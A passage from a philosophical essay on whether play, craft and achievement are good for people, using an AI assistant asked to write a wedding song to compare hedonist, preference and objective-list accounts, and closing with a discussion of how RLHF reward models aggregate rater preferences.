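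Nozick's first reason bears most directly on play. The machine could reproduce everything a chess player feels during a hard game, including the fear of losing, and a simple hedonist has to say that the person in the tank is having as good an evening as the person at the board. Nozick also describes a "result machine", which produces any real-world result you would have produced yourself. He finds "their living of our lives for us" the most disturbing thing about all these machines. An assistant that writes the woman's wedding song for her is much more like the result machine, because the song is real and the friend really hears it. The experience machine would only make her feel as if she were writing one. A hedonist can easily explain what might be wrong with using the assistant, since the woman may miss out on some enjoyment, but has no complaint about the experience machine.

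### Why people refuse to plug in

People often prefer things to stay as they are even when a change would be no worse, which psychologists call status quo bias. In *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, the philosopher Dan Weijers (2013) describes experiments in which students received either a mug or a chocolate bar at random. Only about 10% swapped when given the chance. People who plug into the experience machine would be swapping the only life they have known, so the same bias might explain why people refuse.

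Felipe De Brigard tested this in 2010 by reversing the story. He told students that they were already in a machine and asked whether they wanted to leave. In one version, he didn't describe their real life. In another, they were really in a maximum-security prison, and in a third, they were really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco.

Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tested Nozick's original story and several variations. In the variation designed to be least biased, a stranger called Boris has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. Participants said whether the machine or reality would be best for Boris from now on. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy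 either way.

Later, in *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) offered people a machine that was much more enjoyable than their own lives and free of health problems. In a second version, all their family and friends had already moved into their own machines, so participants would lose contact with them whatever they chose.

| Study | People asked | Choice | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|---|
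| Weijers | 79 students | Enter Nozick's original machine | 84% |
| De Brigard | 24 students | Leave the machine for an undescribed reality | 54% |
| De Brigard | 24 students | Leave the machine for prison | 13% |
| De Brigard | 24 students | Leave the machine for wealth in Monaco | 50% |
| Weijers | 77 students | Advise Boris, who would enjoy the machine more | 45% |
| Rowland | 81 online participants | Advise Boris, equally happy either way | 90% |
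| Weijers | 140 online participants | Enter a more enjoyable machine | 58% |
| Weijers | 101 online participants | The same, with family and friends already in machines | 32% |

De Brigard concluded that people value the life they have, whether or not it is real, as The Chronicle of Higher Education reported at the time. He still defends this view in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), where he adds that aversion to risk may also influence their choices. But if attachment to the status quo were the whole explanation, almost everyone should have stayed in the machine when they knew nothing about the reality outside, and only 46% did. When he added that life outside would be nothing like their life so far, 59% chose to stay. In groups this small, the difference is only a few people.

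Weijers's results allow a rougher but more useful estimate. The proportion favouring the machine rose by about 40 percentage points between Nozick's story and the story about Boris. Weijers attributes 16 of these to removing distractions, such as the worry that the machine might break down, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 12 to dividing Boris's past equally between the machine and reality. Only the last change isolates the status quo, and in an earlier experiment it also made a difference of about 12 points, of borderline statistical significance. Choosing for a stranger probably also weakens people's attachment to their own lives. Even if all of that effect is status quo bias, the bias accounts for about 24 points, while 84% refused the original machine, so it explains some of the refusals but probably a minority.

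People may also have good reasons to keep what they have. The philosopher Basil Smith argued that De Brigard's students were rationally holding on to people and places they valued, an explanation that Weijers (2019), in *There's No Place Like Home*, contrasts with status quo bias. Across the two online versions, support for reality fell from 58% to 32% once family and friends were gone, which suggests that relationships matter a great deal. It is unclear whether this helps the hedonist. People may care about their actual friends and not just the experience of having them, which hedonism can't easily explain. But a world without one's friends is also lonelier, which would increase the machine's advantage in pleasure.

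Rowland's experiment avoids this difficulty by making the two lives equally pleasant, and 73 of the 81 participants still chose reality for Boris. Participants couldn't answer that the two lives were equally good, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a serious flaw. Rowland replies, fairly convincingly, that participants also explained their answers, and only one of the 73 indicated that it made no difference. A better objection, known as the freebie problem, is that someone nearly certain that hedonism is true should still choose reality if they lose no pleasure by doing so, just in case it matters. The experiment therefore shows that people give reality some weight but reveals very little about how much pleasure they would sacrifice for it.

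Most philosophers also say they would refuse the machine. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020, 77% of 1,642 respondents said they would not enter, and 13% said they would. But someone might stay out for other people's sake even if entering would be best for her. Philosophers may not be much better than anyone else at ignoring such considerations. In a 2018 study by Guido Löhr, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they were only slightly more consistent than laypeople across different versions of the thought experiment.

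Hedonists also have replies that don't depend on status quo bias. Feldman suspects that critics judge the life in the machine as observers instead of imagining it from the inside, where nothing seems missing. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer think that moral judgment distorts the comparison, because a real novelist or scientist contributes something to the world, which makes her life seem better even if it is no better for her. Matthew Silverstein argues that pleasure shapes all our desires, including the desire for reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that his argument relies on a disputed theory of motivation, and that people who refuse the machine seem to be counterexamples.

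### The paradox of hedonism and flow

Roger Crisp's reply starts from the paradox of hedonism, that people usually get more pleasure when they are not aiming at it. A chess player who keeps checking whether she is having fun isn't concentrating on the board, and will probably have less fun. If she believes that the game is worth playing for its own sake, she can lose herself in it. Crisp suggests that our intuitions about the value of real activities may be useful in this way without being accurate. This explains how people could come to believe that play has value of its own even if hedonism is true, but it gives no independent reason to think that they are wrong.

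The paradox doesn't make hedonism inconsistent, because hedonism is a theory of what is good for people and doesn't require them to think about pleasure while they play.

The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi spent decades studying this kind of absorption. In the 1960s, he noticed that painters would concentrate intensely on a canvas and lose interest in it as soon as they finished. He later interviewed rock climbers, chess players, dancers and surgeons, many of whom described being so absorbed that they forgot themselves and lost track of time. He called this state "flow". It tends to occur when a person has clear goals, can see immediately how she is doing, and faces a challenge that stretches her skill without overwhelming it. She becomes anxious if the task is too hard and bored if it is too easy. As her skill improves, she needs harder challenges to stay in flow.

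Csikszentmihalyi studied flow in daily life by giving people pagers that went off at random times. At each signal, they recorded what they were doing and how they felt. In a study published in 1989, he and Judith LeFevre followed 78 working adults this way for a week. People reported better experiences on most measures when both the challenge and their skill were high, and most of these moments came at work. Yet they were more motivated during leisure than at work, regardless of how good the experience was.

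On the preference account, this evidence makes it harder to decide which of a person's wants should count, whereas a hedonist can simply take it as a reason to distrust what people feel like doing. The woman may come home tired and want to watch television, even though she would enjoy the evening more if she worked on her song.

A hedonist therefore has a good reason to protect challenge. An assistant that supplied a finished verse whenever a songwriter got stuck would remove the difficulty that made writing absorbing, while a hint at the right moment might keep her going. But this reason holds only while the challenge produces more pleasure than the alternatives. A hedonist would tell someone who finds songwriting merely stressful to stop, unless it was likely to become enjoyable later or to bring her other pleasures.

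Flow also raises a difficulty for hedonism. Csikszentmihalyi observed that people in flow are often too absorbed to notice whether they are happy, and may feel happy only afterwards. If pleasure is a distinct feeling, some of the best hours of a climber's life might contain little of it. Feldman's account doesn't obviously help, since a climber concentrating on her next hold is hardly thinking about how pleased she is to be climbing. Hedonists need a conception of enjoyment broad enough to include people who are happily absorbed in an activity without thinking about their enjoyment.

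### An assistant that aims at pleasure

Suppose an assistant tries to give the woman as much pleasure as possible, and can either encourage her to write the song or show her comedy it has chosen. Writing is frustrating at first, so she rates the first hour at −2, the second at 1 and the third at 4. She later gets another 3 from remembering the evening and 4 from singing the song at the wedding. The comedy gives her 3 in each of the three hours and nothing afterwards.

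After an hour, the comedy is ahead of writing in total pleasure by 3 to −2, and at the end of the evening it is ahead by 9 to 3. But once the wedding is over, writing is ahead by 10 to 9. An assistant that relied on immediate ratings or time spent watching would choose the comedy and give her less pleasure overall. It would leave out fecundity, the tendency of one pleasure to lead to others, which is already on Bentham's list. Hedonists don't have to defend that choice, because the mistake is in how the assistant measures pleasure.

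But if she rated the comedy at 4 an hour, its total would be 12, and it would be the better evening on a hedonist view even if pleasure were measured perfectly. If the totals were equal, Bentham would count the two evenings as equally good. Mill might still rank the songwriting higher, provided that people who knew both pleasures well preferred it, though it would remain unclear whether they were judging pleasure or something else.

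Many people will think that an evening of writing has some advantage over an equally pleasant evening spent another way, and that a lifetime of such evenings certainly does. This is an objection to hedonism itself, so better measurement of pleasure can't remove it. It is uncertain how strong the objection is. The experience machine experiments suggest that most people care about more than how their lives feel, but also that many will give up contact with reality for enough extra enjoyment.

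Over the years, effortless entertainment may rarely please people as much as a suitable challenge does, and experiments can measure how enjoyment changes when an AI takes over the effort. But entertainment is improving, and an assistant that knows someone well could speed this up. A hedonist would have to welcome the improvement, and would have less reason to protect play and craft as the effortless alternatives became more enjoyable.

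## Play, craft and achievement as goods in themselves

If play is good for people only because they enjoy it, television they enjoyed as much could replace it. On an objective-list account it couldn't, as long as the list includes play or something that playing involves. Parfit's examples include knowledge, rational activity, being a good parent, the awareness of true beauty and the development of one's abilities, but not play. A woman who learns to write songs is developing an ability, but children chasing each other round a garden may not be. *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being* (Fletcher, 2013) lists achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue, but not play.

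Two well-known lists do include play. The legal philosopher John Finnis, in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980), counts it as one of seven basic goods, along with life, knowledge, aesthetic experience, friendship, practical reasonableness and religion. By play he means any performance that has no point beyond itself, whether strenuous or relaxed, solitary or social, with or without rules. In later work with Germain Grisez and Joseph Boyle, he broadened this good to skilful performance in work and play, which includes craft. Martha Nussbaum's ten central capabilities, which she thinks governments should secure for everyone, include being able to laugh, play and enjoy recreation. Her list is part of a theory of justice and covers the opportunity to play, so someone who could play but prefers to work all the time still has the capability.

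To test whether something belongs on a list of goods, Fletcher suggests imagining two people who have all the listed goods in equal amounts, then giving one of them the extra item and asking whether her life is now better. If two children were equally happy and had equally good friends, but one spent her afternoons playing while the other watched videos, most people would probably say that the first had the better childhood. But that judgment is surely based partly on what play teaches, and Fletcher warns that instrumental value can distract us in this way. He also leaves knowledge off his list because he thinks achievement and virtue already account for the cases where it seems good for someone. Similarly, he could say that play is good because of the pleasure, friendship and achievement that people find in it.

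A bare list of goods doesn't explain why its items are good, and perfectionists try to explain this by appealing to human capacities. In *Perfectionism* (1993), Thomas Hurka argues that a good life develops the capacities essential to human beings, which he takes to be their physical powers and their theoretical and practical reason. Knowledge is then good because it exercises theoretical reason, and achievement because it exercises practical reason. Hurka is mostly concerned with what makes a life good, which differs slightly from what makes it good for the person living it, but others have turned the theory into an account of welfare.

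### Suits's definition of a game

Philosophers who ask what is good about play usually start with games, because games have a good definition. Bernard Suits defined playing a game in *The Grasshopper* (1978) as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Hurka sets out the parts of this definition in *Games and the Good*, where he and Tasioulas debate what it implies about the value of games.

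A player has a goal that we can describe without mentioning the game. In golf, the goal is to get a ball into a hole. The rules forbid the most efficient ways of reaching this goal, such as carrying the ball down the fairway and dropping it in. Within the rules, a golfer takes as few strokes as she can, but the method as a whole is deliberately inefficient. To be playing, she must also accept the rules for the sake of the game they make possible. A farmer who harvests by hand because he can't afford a machine also uses an inefficient method, but he isn't playing, since he would gladly use the machine.

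AI assistants may turn more activities into games in Suits's sense. Suppose the woman with the wedding needs a song by Saturday. An assistant could write one in two seconds, but she writes it herself because she wants the challenge. She is playing a game, because she has accepted an unnecessary obstacle for the sake of the activity it makes possible. If she writes the song herself because her friend would treasure something in her own words, she has accepted the slower method for the sake of the result. Suits's definition doesn't cover that case, which is craft or simply kindness.

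The definition also leaves out a good deal of play. A child rolling down a hill has no goal and no rules, and Nguyen's *Games* adds make-believe and storytelling games, in which players may face no real obstacles. According to Ridge's *Games and the Good Life* (2021), John Tasioulas objects that the definition is too broad as well, because states waging a lawful war accept rules that make it harder to repel an attacker, and nobody thinks they are playing. Suits has still described an important kind of activity, even if it isn't exactly what we call a game.

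### The value of difficulty

Hurka argues that the rules of a good game make it difficult, and that difficult activities are good in themselves. He points out that tying a shoelace isn't an achievement for most people, and that building a successful business is a greater achievement than making a single sale. He thinks difficulty best explains these differences. He also sees achievement as the practical counterpart of knowledge. When someone knows something, her mind matches the world, and when she achieves something, she has made the world match her mind. The match isn't a matter of luck in either case. Knowledge and achievement are both missing from the experience machine.

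Much of the difficulty he has in mind is complexity. In a model that he admits is artificial, each goal a person achieves is worth one unit, plus one more for every other goal she achieved as a means to it. Seven unconnected goals are worth 7 units. If one main goal instead depends on two others, and each of those depends on two more, the total is 17 units, because the main goal is worth 7, the two in the middle 3 each, and the four at the bottom 1 each.

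Hurka adds a separate good for people who play a game because it is hard. Many philosophers have held that if something is good, loving it for what makes it good is also good, as with benevolence, which is a love of other people's happiness. A golfer who plays purely for money gets the value of doing something difficult, while one who loves the difficulty also gets the value of that love.

Hurka still ranks games below equally difficult activities that produce something valuable, so he thinks Garry Kasparov's chess deserves less admiration than Nelson Mandela's politics. By the same reasoning, writing a song that delights a friend is better than solving an equally hard puzzle. Hurka also accepts that when two baseball teams play equally well, the winners' play was better in itself, because a goal adds value only if the person achieves it. Success may matter in this way for someone trying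 to cure a disease, but it is hard to believe that it does in a game both teams loved.

Gwen Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, defines an achievement as a difficult process, competently carried out, that ends in some product. She understands difficulty as effort, so a man with one arm achieves something by tying his shoes, while someone who reaches the top of Everest by helicopter does not. The product can be worthless, like being on the far side of a finish line. The process must be competent because hopelessly confused effort doesn't earn credit, though a lucky discovery like penicillin still can. Bradford explains the value of achievements with a perfectionist theory that adds the will to the list of characteristic human capacities. On this view, achievements are good because difficult activities exercise the will and competent ones exercise reason.

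This seems to give people a reason to wash their clothes on a washboard. Bradford accepts this, and points out that people bake bread and brew beer at home when they could easily buy better. Most of us shouldn't do our laundry by hand, because we have more valuable achievements to pursue, such as raising children. Likewise, doing the expense report without help might be a tiny achievement, but almost any other use of the hour would be better.

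The violinist Jascha Heifetz is a hard case for effort-based accounts of achievement, because he played Paganini's notoriously difficult caprices with apparent ease. If achievement takes effort, this wasn't much of an achievement for him. Hirji (2019), in *Not Always Worth the Effort*, concludes that such accounts focus too much on the will. Hirji argues instead that an achievement is an activity that fully exercises any of several human capacities, which can include creativity and physical skill. This fits craft much better. A joiner who has cut ten thousand dovetails finds the next one easy, and it would be perverse to say her work was worth more when she was struggling.

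### Practices, shaped struggles and freedom

Alasdair MacIntyre gives a different account of skilled activity in *After Virtue* (1981). He describes a child who doesn't want to learn chess, so an adult gives him sweets for playing and more for winning. While sweets are all the child wants, he has every reason to cheat. But he may come to care about the analytical skill and strategic imagination that chess demands, and if he cheated then, he would be cheating only himself. Sweets are an external good, which he could get in other ways. The goods of chess are internal to it, because nobody can have them, or properly judge them, without playing chess or a very similar game.

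MacIntyre thinks internal goods belong to practices, meaning complex cooperative activities with standards of excellence that newcomers have to learn. Chess, farming and architecture are practices, but noughts and crosses, planting turnips and bricklaying are not. On this account, an assistant can give the woman a song, and perhaps the applause, but not the experience of hearing why a line is wrong and finding the one that works. This applies only if she takes the standards of songwriting seriously. Someone who writes four silly verses for fun is outside the practice, though she may still enjoy herself very much.

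Nguyen thinks difficulty is too common to explain what is special about games, since curing cancer is also difficult and is more useful. Many games are distinctive because players can reverse the usual order of motives and take up an end for the sake of the means. Someone playing charades aims to win, but her purpose is to have fun with her friends, so she has failed if she wins by making everyone miserable. Designers choose players' goals, abilities and obstacles. They can therefore make the struggle interesting or even beautiful, and let players experience the elegance of their own decisions.

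One of Nguyen's examples is *Sign*, a role-playing game based on the deaf children who invented a sign language at a Nicaraguan school in the 1970s. Each player has a private truth to communicate, such as a fear of turning out like her parents. Nobody may speak, and the players have only the few signs they invent as they go. A translator would make the goal trivial to reach and leave the players with nothing to do.

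Hurka (2022), reviewing the book, agrees that games offer these experiences and that they are worth having, but doubts that they contribute as much to the value of games as difficult achievement does. He is rightly puzzled by Nguyen's complaint about difficulty, because something can make games good without being unique to them. For example, friendship is a good reason to join a bridge club even though people can also find it elsewhere.

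Gingerich (2018), in *Freedom and the Value of Games*, accepts that difficulty matters but argues that games are also valuable because they let people experience their choices as open. Nobody has to play, so starting a game is a free act, and many games leave room for choice once they begin. In the drawing game Pictionary, a player can get a teammate to guess a word in many ways. An expert at draughts who can always see the best move lacks this freedom, as does someone repeating a chore in a computer game to make her character stronger. An AI assistant that told a beginner the best move every turn would improve her play but make her choices feel much less open.

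These accounts cover different activities. Finnis, Nussbaum and Tasioulas all include unstructured play. Tasioulas argues that play, not achievement, is the main good in playing games. Hurka's and Bradford's accounts cover chess and songwriting but not rolling down a hill, because it is too easy. Nguyen's account is about rule-bound struggles, and MacIntyre's is about activities with shared standards. Gingerich writes about games, though he allows that play and artistic creation can also feel purely optional.

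Ridge tries to account for both play and achievement. He defines play as unscripted activity that someone does for the fun of it. He argues that doing something for its own sake isn't enough to make it play, because people may contemplate God for its own sake and would be offended to hear it called play. He cites a study by Smith and Vollstedt in which intrinsic motivation made hardly any difference to whether ordinary people recognised an activity as play. His definition seems too narrow to cover a tense game of chess, which players can certainly treat as play, but it does describe what the accounts based on difficulty miss.

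Ridge also observes that chess players rarely say they play to achieve something. They talk about beautiful combinations, friendly banter, or an engaging challenge. The difference between an achievement and a challenge matters because people can fail. If the woman never finishes her song, she has achieved little, but she may still have had three absorbing evenings. Klein (2018), in *The Value of Play and the Good Human Life*, makes a compatible point about play in general. People choose play for itself, but it is also part of a good life, so they can benefit from it even when the benefit isn't why they play.

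### Pointless difficulty

Ridge describes how Tasioulas tests the value of difficulty with a new version of the grass-counter. Joe counts the blades of grass on as many lawns as he can in a year. He works by hand for twelve hours a day, fasts every other day, and has to remember every total. He finds this fulfilling but gets little pleasure from it. Joe has invented a very difficult game and become extremely good at it, so on Hurka's account he seems to have achieved something valuable. Tasioulas thinks there is almost nothing valuable about it.

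He then supposes that Joe counts grass for only a few days a year, enjoys it, doesn't take it too seriously, and competes with other counters at an annual festival, which would make Joe's skill much easier to admire. Tasioulas concludes that difficulty is valuable only when the activity is already worthwhile in some other way, and that in games this other value is typically play. Ridge agrees that something else has to make the activity worthwhile, but thinks it could also be beauty, symbolic meaning or even improved health.

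Ridge's test case is a man who spent 66 years growing the world's longest fingernails, at the cost of constant pain and the use of his left hand. This took enormous perseverance, and Bradford could say that the perseverance gave the achievement some value, though the pain may have outweighed it. Ridge replies that perseverance is a good trait for the man to have, but it doesn't follow that every use of it is good. He argues that an exercise of will is excellent only when it aims at something worthwhile.

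Ridge acknowledges that the two sides may differ only on whether such achievements have a little value or none. Either way, simply making things harder would bring people little or no benefit. For example, an assistant that hid its answers behind tedious puzzles would add difficulty but probably no value.

If we change one feature of the songwriting at a time, no single feature seems essential. If the woman is so practised that the verses come easily, her skill still seems worth exercising. If she is a clumsy beginner, she can still enjoy herself, and if the work is a slog, she may be right to be proud of it afterwards. Freedom is harder to remove, because if her boss ordered her to write the song, it would no longer be play, though it could still be good craft. My examples can't settle the matter, but they fit the view that play depends mainly on freedom and enjoyment, and craft mainly on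 skill. On that view, difficulty matters because it draws out skill and holds people's attention.

### Handing over part of the work

When people want help with part of a task, as they often do, it matters which part they hand over. Hurka's model can be extended to this question. Suppose a song needs words and a tune. The woman must choose memories and find rhymes for the words, and shape a melody and pick chords for the tune. Counting the song, the words and the tune themselves, that makes seven goals, arranged as in his example. If she earns units only for goals she achieves herself, the totals are as follows.

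| The assistant's part | Her part | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | 17 |
| Finding the rhymes | Everything else | 14 |
| The whole tune | The words, and joining them to the tune | 9 |
| The memories, rhymes, melody and chords | Combining these into words, a tune and a song | 5 |
| Combining everything | The memories, rhymes, melody and chords, as four separate jobs | 4 |

She loses only 3 units by getting help with one small step, and 8 by giving up the tune. So partial help lessens the achievement but can leave most of it intact. The model's steps are all equally hard, though. On Bradford's account, it would matter more whether she found the rhymes difficult. If she did, handing them over might remove most of the effort. She would lose little by letting the assistant pick the chords if they bored her and came easily.

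The model also makes directing the work only slightly better than following instructions, by 5 units to 4. Many people would expect a bigger gap. Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, distinguish workers who plan what a machine does from workers who carry out a machine's plans, and start from the intuition that directing the machine is the more valuable achievement. They assess an achievement by the value of its output, the person's causal contribution, the effort and time she put in, and how voluntary it was. The woman who requests a wedding song in one line is technically directing the machine, but she has contributed only that line of the plan, with almost no effort or time, so her achievement is tiny even if the song is wonderful.

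Cao (2026), in *What Makes Creation Human?*, argues that authorship requires a person's reasons to shape the work as it develops, though this alone is not sufficient. The person must be able to form and revise those reasons along the way, reflect on them, change the work's direction because of them, and reject what the AI system would do by default. Cao rejects counting steps as a way to judge authorship, because someone can write dozens of prompts and choose the final version while staying within the possibilities the system offers.

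If this is right, the woman could hand over many of the rhymes and still be the author, as long as she decided what the song was about and threw out the verses that didn't sound like her friend. This account explains well why the judgments matter most in a song, but it works less well for handicrafts. A knitter who designs a jumper and has a machine knit it may be its author, but she hasn't done any knitting, and knitting may be what she loves.

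### Arbitrariness, elitism and alienation

Critics of objective lists often ask who decided what goes on them. Fletcher replies that every theory of welfare has to stop explaining somewhere. Hedonists can't say much about why pleasure is good for people, and preference theorists can't say much about why getting what one wants is. We can also test and revise a list by comparing imaginary lives. This seems a fair answer to the charge that lists are uniquely arbitrary, but the disagreement over play shows that the tests don't always give a clear result. Perfectionists can explain the items on their lists, but they still have to say which human capacities count. Bradford includes the will among them, which changes what the theory says about effort.

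The worry about elitism concerns both what the lists contain and what people might do with them. Fletcher points out that a list only describes what is good for people, which doesn't entitle anyone to force it on them. The content can still be snobbish, and an account that measures value by complexity will rank chess above bingo. Tasioulas objects to Hurka's view partly because it applies the standards of the work ethic to play. If play itself is on the list, a pensioner's weekly bingo counts without having to be an achievement. Bradford's account is also less elitist than it sounds, because difficulty depends on the person. She counts subsistence farmers, stay-at-home parents and keen amateur carpenters as living lives of achievement.

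The most serious objection concerns alienation. Railton, whose own account relies on an ideal adviser, wrote that it would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good" to suppose that this good might fail to engage the person. A theory on which certain kinds of work are good for people implies that someone who hated every minute of that work would be doing well, which is very hard to accept.

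Fletcher answers that every good on his list involves the person's attitudes. Nobody can have a friend without caring about someone, or achieve something without aiming at it. So the woman can't receive the good of achievement while being wholly unmoved by what she is doing. But this reply only covers goods that people have. A woman with no interest in writing songs might also lack a possible achievement, and the list implies that her life could be better in a way that doesn't interest her. Aiming at something can also involve little engagement, since a bored professional golfer still aims at the hole.

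Hybrid accounts hold that a listed good benefits a person only if she also wants it, cares about it or enjoys it. At the end of his discussion, Parfit considered a view like this, that what is good for people is to have knowledge, rational activity, love and the awareness of beauty while strongly wanting them. On such a view, a person does not benefit from an achievement she does not want, or from getting something worthless that she strongly wants.

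Strict hybrid theories can be too demanding, because they count something as good for a person only if it is on the list and she cares about it. A depressed scientist who finds a cure but can't bring herself to care about it would get no benefit from the discovery, and simple pleasures like a warm bath would count for nothing unless they were on the list. In a milder version, listed goods have some value anyway, and more when the person cares about them. The scientist would then get some benefit from her discovery, but the alienation problem partly returns, since something can be good for a person who doesn't care about it.

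### The wedding song on each account

The table compares the three accounts and the strict hybrid on the original request. Suppose that writing the song would be an achievement for the woman, and that if she wants to write it, she wants this more than a better song. The table shows whether she loses something good for her when the assistant writes it instead.

| | Preference account | Hedonism | Objective list | Strict hybrid |
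|---|---|---|---|---|
| She wants to write it and would enjoy it | Yes | Yes, unless she enjoys the time as much some other way | Yes | Yes |
| She wants to write it but wouldn't enjoy it | Yes | No, unless it brings her pleasure later | Yes | Yes, if wanting is enough |
| She doesn't want to write it but would enjoy it | No, unless she would want to if she were better informed | Yes, unless she enjoys the time as much some other way | Yes | Yes, if enjoying is enough |
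| She doesn't want to write it and wouldn't enjoy it | No | No | Yes | No |

When someone wants to write a song and would enjoy it, theories of welfare largely agree that writing it is good for them. That agreement probably extends to whole lives. In remarks published by Harvard (2025), the Harvard philosopher Jeff Behrends said that nearly all the main theories will agree that a typical good life involves a struggle for achievement. An assistant therefore doesn't need to know which theory is correct to see that it should be careful when helping someone who has been looking forward to writing.

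The hybrid and preference accounts both imply that writing would not benefit the woman who neither wants to write nor would enjoy it, but they differ on what would happen if a friend got her interested. On the hybrid account, she could then benefit from a good that was previously unavailable to her, whereas on the preference account she would have acquired a new desire, and it is much less clear that satisfying it would leave her better off than never having had it.

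Only the plain objective list theory implies that she is missing something as she is, and even that theory doesn't imply that she should write the song herself. Achievement and play are general goods, and she may get plenty of both from gardening, five-a-side football or her job. An assistant would have to know a great deal about the rest of her life to tell whether she lacks them, and a request for a wedding song contains almost none of that information.

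## What training for helpfulness rewards and leaves out

The assistant has to respond to the request for a wedding song while knowing almost nothing about the woman who typed it, so it gives the kinds of answer that its training rewarded. A finished song is easy to reward because anyone can read it and judge whether it is good. An evening of songwriting is much harder to reward because the woman hasn't had it yet, so assistants may well neglect it.

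### From a rating to a reward

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) outlines the usual training method. Developers first train a language model on a huge amount of text. The model can then write a song, but it doesn't reliably do what users ask. Next, the developers have it produce different answers to the same request, and people choose between them. For the wedding request, one answer might be a finished song in three verses, and another might be a few guiding questions, such as how the couple met and which story the friend always tells.

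Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which takes a request and an answer and predicts, as a single number, how highly people would rate the answer. They then adjust the assistant over many rounds so that its answers score higher, without needing anyone to read them. Researchers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Developers now use AI as well as people to judge an assistant's answers. They write down how they want the assistant to behave and have an AI apply the document. Laukkonen and colleagues describe one version, in which the model criticises its own answers against explicit principles to produce new training examples. But human feedback still plays a central part, according to Sharma and colleagues.

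*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists some of the decisions developers make: who the raters are, which qualities they should judge, how to word their instructions, and whether to preserve their disagreements or average them out. Technical reports often justify these decisions only in part, or not at all. Yet the decisions probably matter more for play and craft than the algorithm does. Laukkonen and colleagues point out that the algorithm technically favors no value system. If developers told raters to prefer answers that leave the user something to do, the same procedure would produce an assistant that asks guiding questions, quite possibly even when the user just wants an expense report done.

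### One score for everyone

Developers commonly fit the reward model with the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns the gap between two rewards into the probability that a rater prefers one answer to the other:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards for answers A and B. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. This is the formula for fallible choice again, with two options and β set to 1.

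Suppose 75% of raters choose the finished song (A) over the guiding questions (B), so the odds are 3 to 1. Under this formula the odds equal exp(r_A − r_B), so the gap between the rewards must be ln 3, or about 1.1. The finished song then ranks first for every user who types the same request, including those who wanted to write their own. The woman didn't say that she wanted help writing her own song. If she had, raters would presumably have chosen differently, and the reward model could have learned that.

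A 75% majority can arise in different ways. Every rater might pick the song three times out of four, or three-quarters of raters might always want the song while the rest always want the questions. The gap is 1.1 either way. Giving everyone a song is reasonable if users are like the raters in the first case, but in the second it gives a quarter of them the wrong thing every time. With 1.2 million such requests a week, that would be 300,000 people.

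A vote for the questions also counts once, however much the voter cares. Suppose three of four users would each gain 1 from the finished song and the fourth would lose 5. The song wins the vote three to one, but giving it to all four leaves them worse off by 2 in total, if it makes sense to add gains and losses across people.

Training can exaggerate the majority as well. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward when the assistant moves too far from the model they started with. The assistant then does best by giving each answer with a probability of

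π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / λ)

where π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model would have given answer y, r(y) is the answer's reward, and λ is the strength of the penalty. Say the starting model gave songs and questions equally often. With λ at 1, the trained assistant gives three songs for every set of questions, just as the raters would. With λ at 0.5 the ratio is 9 to 1, and at 0.1 it is 59,049 to 1, so the minority's answer has practically disappeared.

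Matching the raters' proportions would serve divided users worse than always following the majority, even if it might seem fairer. If 75% of users want songs and 25% want questions, an assistant that gave songs to a random 75% and questions to the rest would give people what they wanted 62.5% of the time. One that always gave songs would be right 75% of the time. To do better, the assistant has to find out what each user wants. Asking would settle this for nearly everyone, but it would add a message that most of them didn't need.

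### What a rater can't see

A rater compares the two answers on the spot, so she can't know whether the friend will cry at the wedding or whether the woman will ever write another song. Sharma and colleagues note that most preference data capture short-term preferences, so an assistant trained on them may fail to serve people's long-term interests.

The rater also sees only text. That text doesn't show the woman's evenings with a guitar or her crossed-out second verse, and any preference she has about how the song gets written can affect the reward only if the rater thinks to judge it. The rater is usually someone else. A paid rater has no personal stake in the wedding, and can judge whether a song scans much more easily than whether a stranger would rather have written it. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), longer answers tend to look more helpful to raters, who also sometimes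 prefer a fluent answer that is wrong. Three verses and a chorus therefore probably look more helpful than three short questions.

Unstated wishes are a somewhat different problem, since researchers can do something about them within the same method. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) has annotators judge a clarifying question by whether the final output matches the interpretation they had in mind, which gives the question credit for what it reveals. A direct answer that does equally well ranks higher, so that the assistant doesn't ask needlessly. That rule is right for expense reports, but when a user asks for a song, it counts the exchange only as a burden, even if she would have enjoyed being asked about her friend.

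Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that raters often construct their preferences when asked, or have no real opinion at all. In two datasets of ratings, they removed the annotators whose answers were most inconsistent. This reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. If people's judgments about harm are this unstable, their views on how a stranger should spend her evenings are probably not much more stable, but the reward model will still treat them as preferences.

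### How a score can replace the aim

Nguyen, the philosopher of games, also describes a danger he calls value capture. A person with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and she begins to base her decisions on that version instead. For instance, someone buys a step counter to get healthier and ends up caring more about the steps than about her health.

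Value capture can affect the people who build a reward model, but not the model itself, which never had a richer aim to lose. A team may start out wanting to make users' lives better and choose ratings as a practical stand-in. If they work every day to raise the ratings, they may gradually come to take "better" to mean "rated higher". Nguyen thinks simple scores do much less damage in games, where players can drop them at the end. The charades player who badly wanted to win goes back to caring about her friends. A company's scores have no such end point, and its revenue may depend on them.

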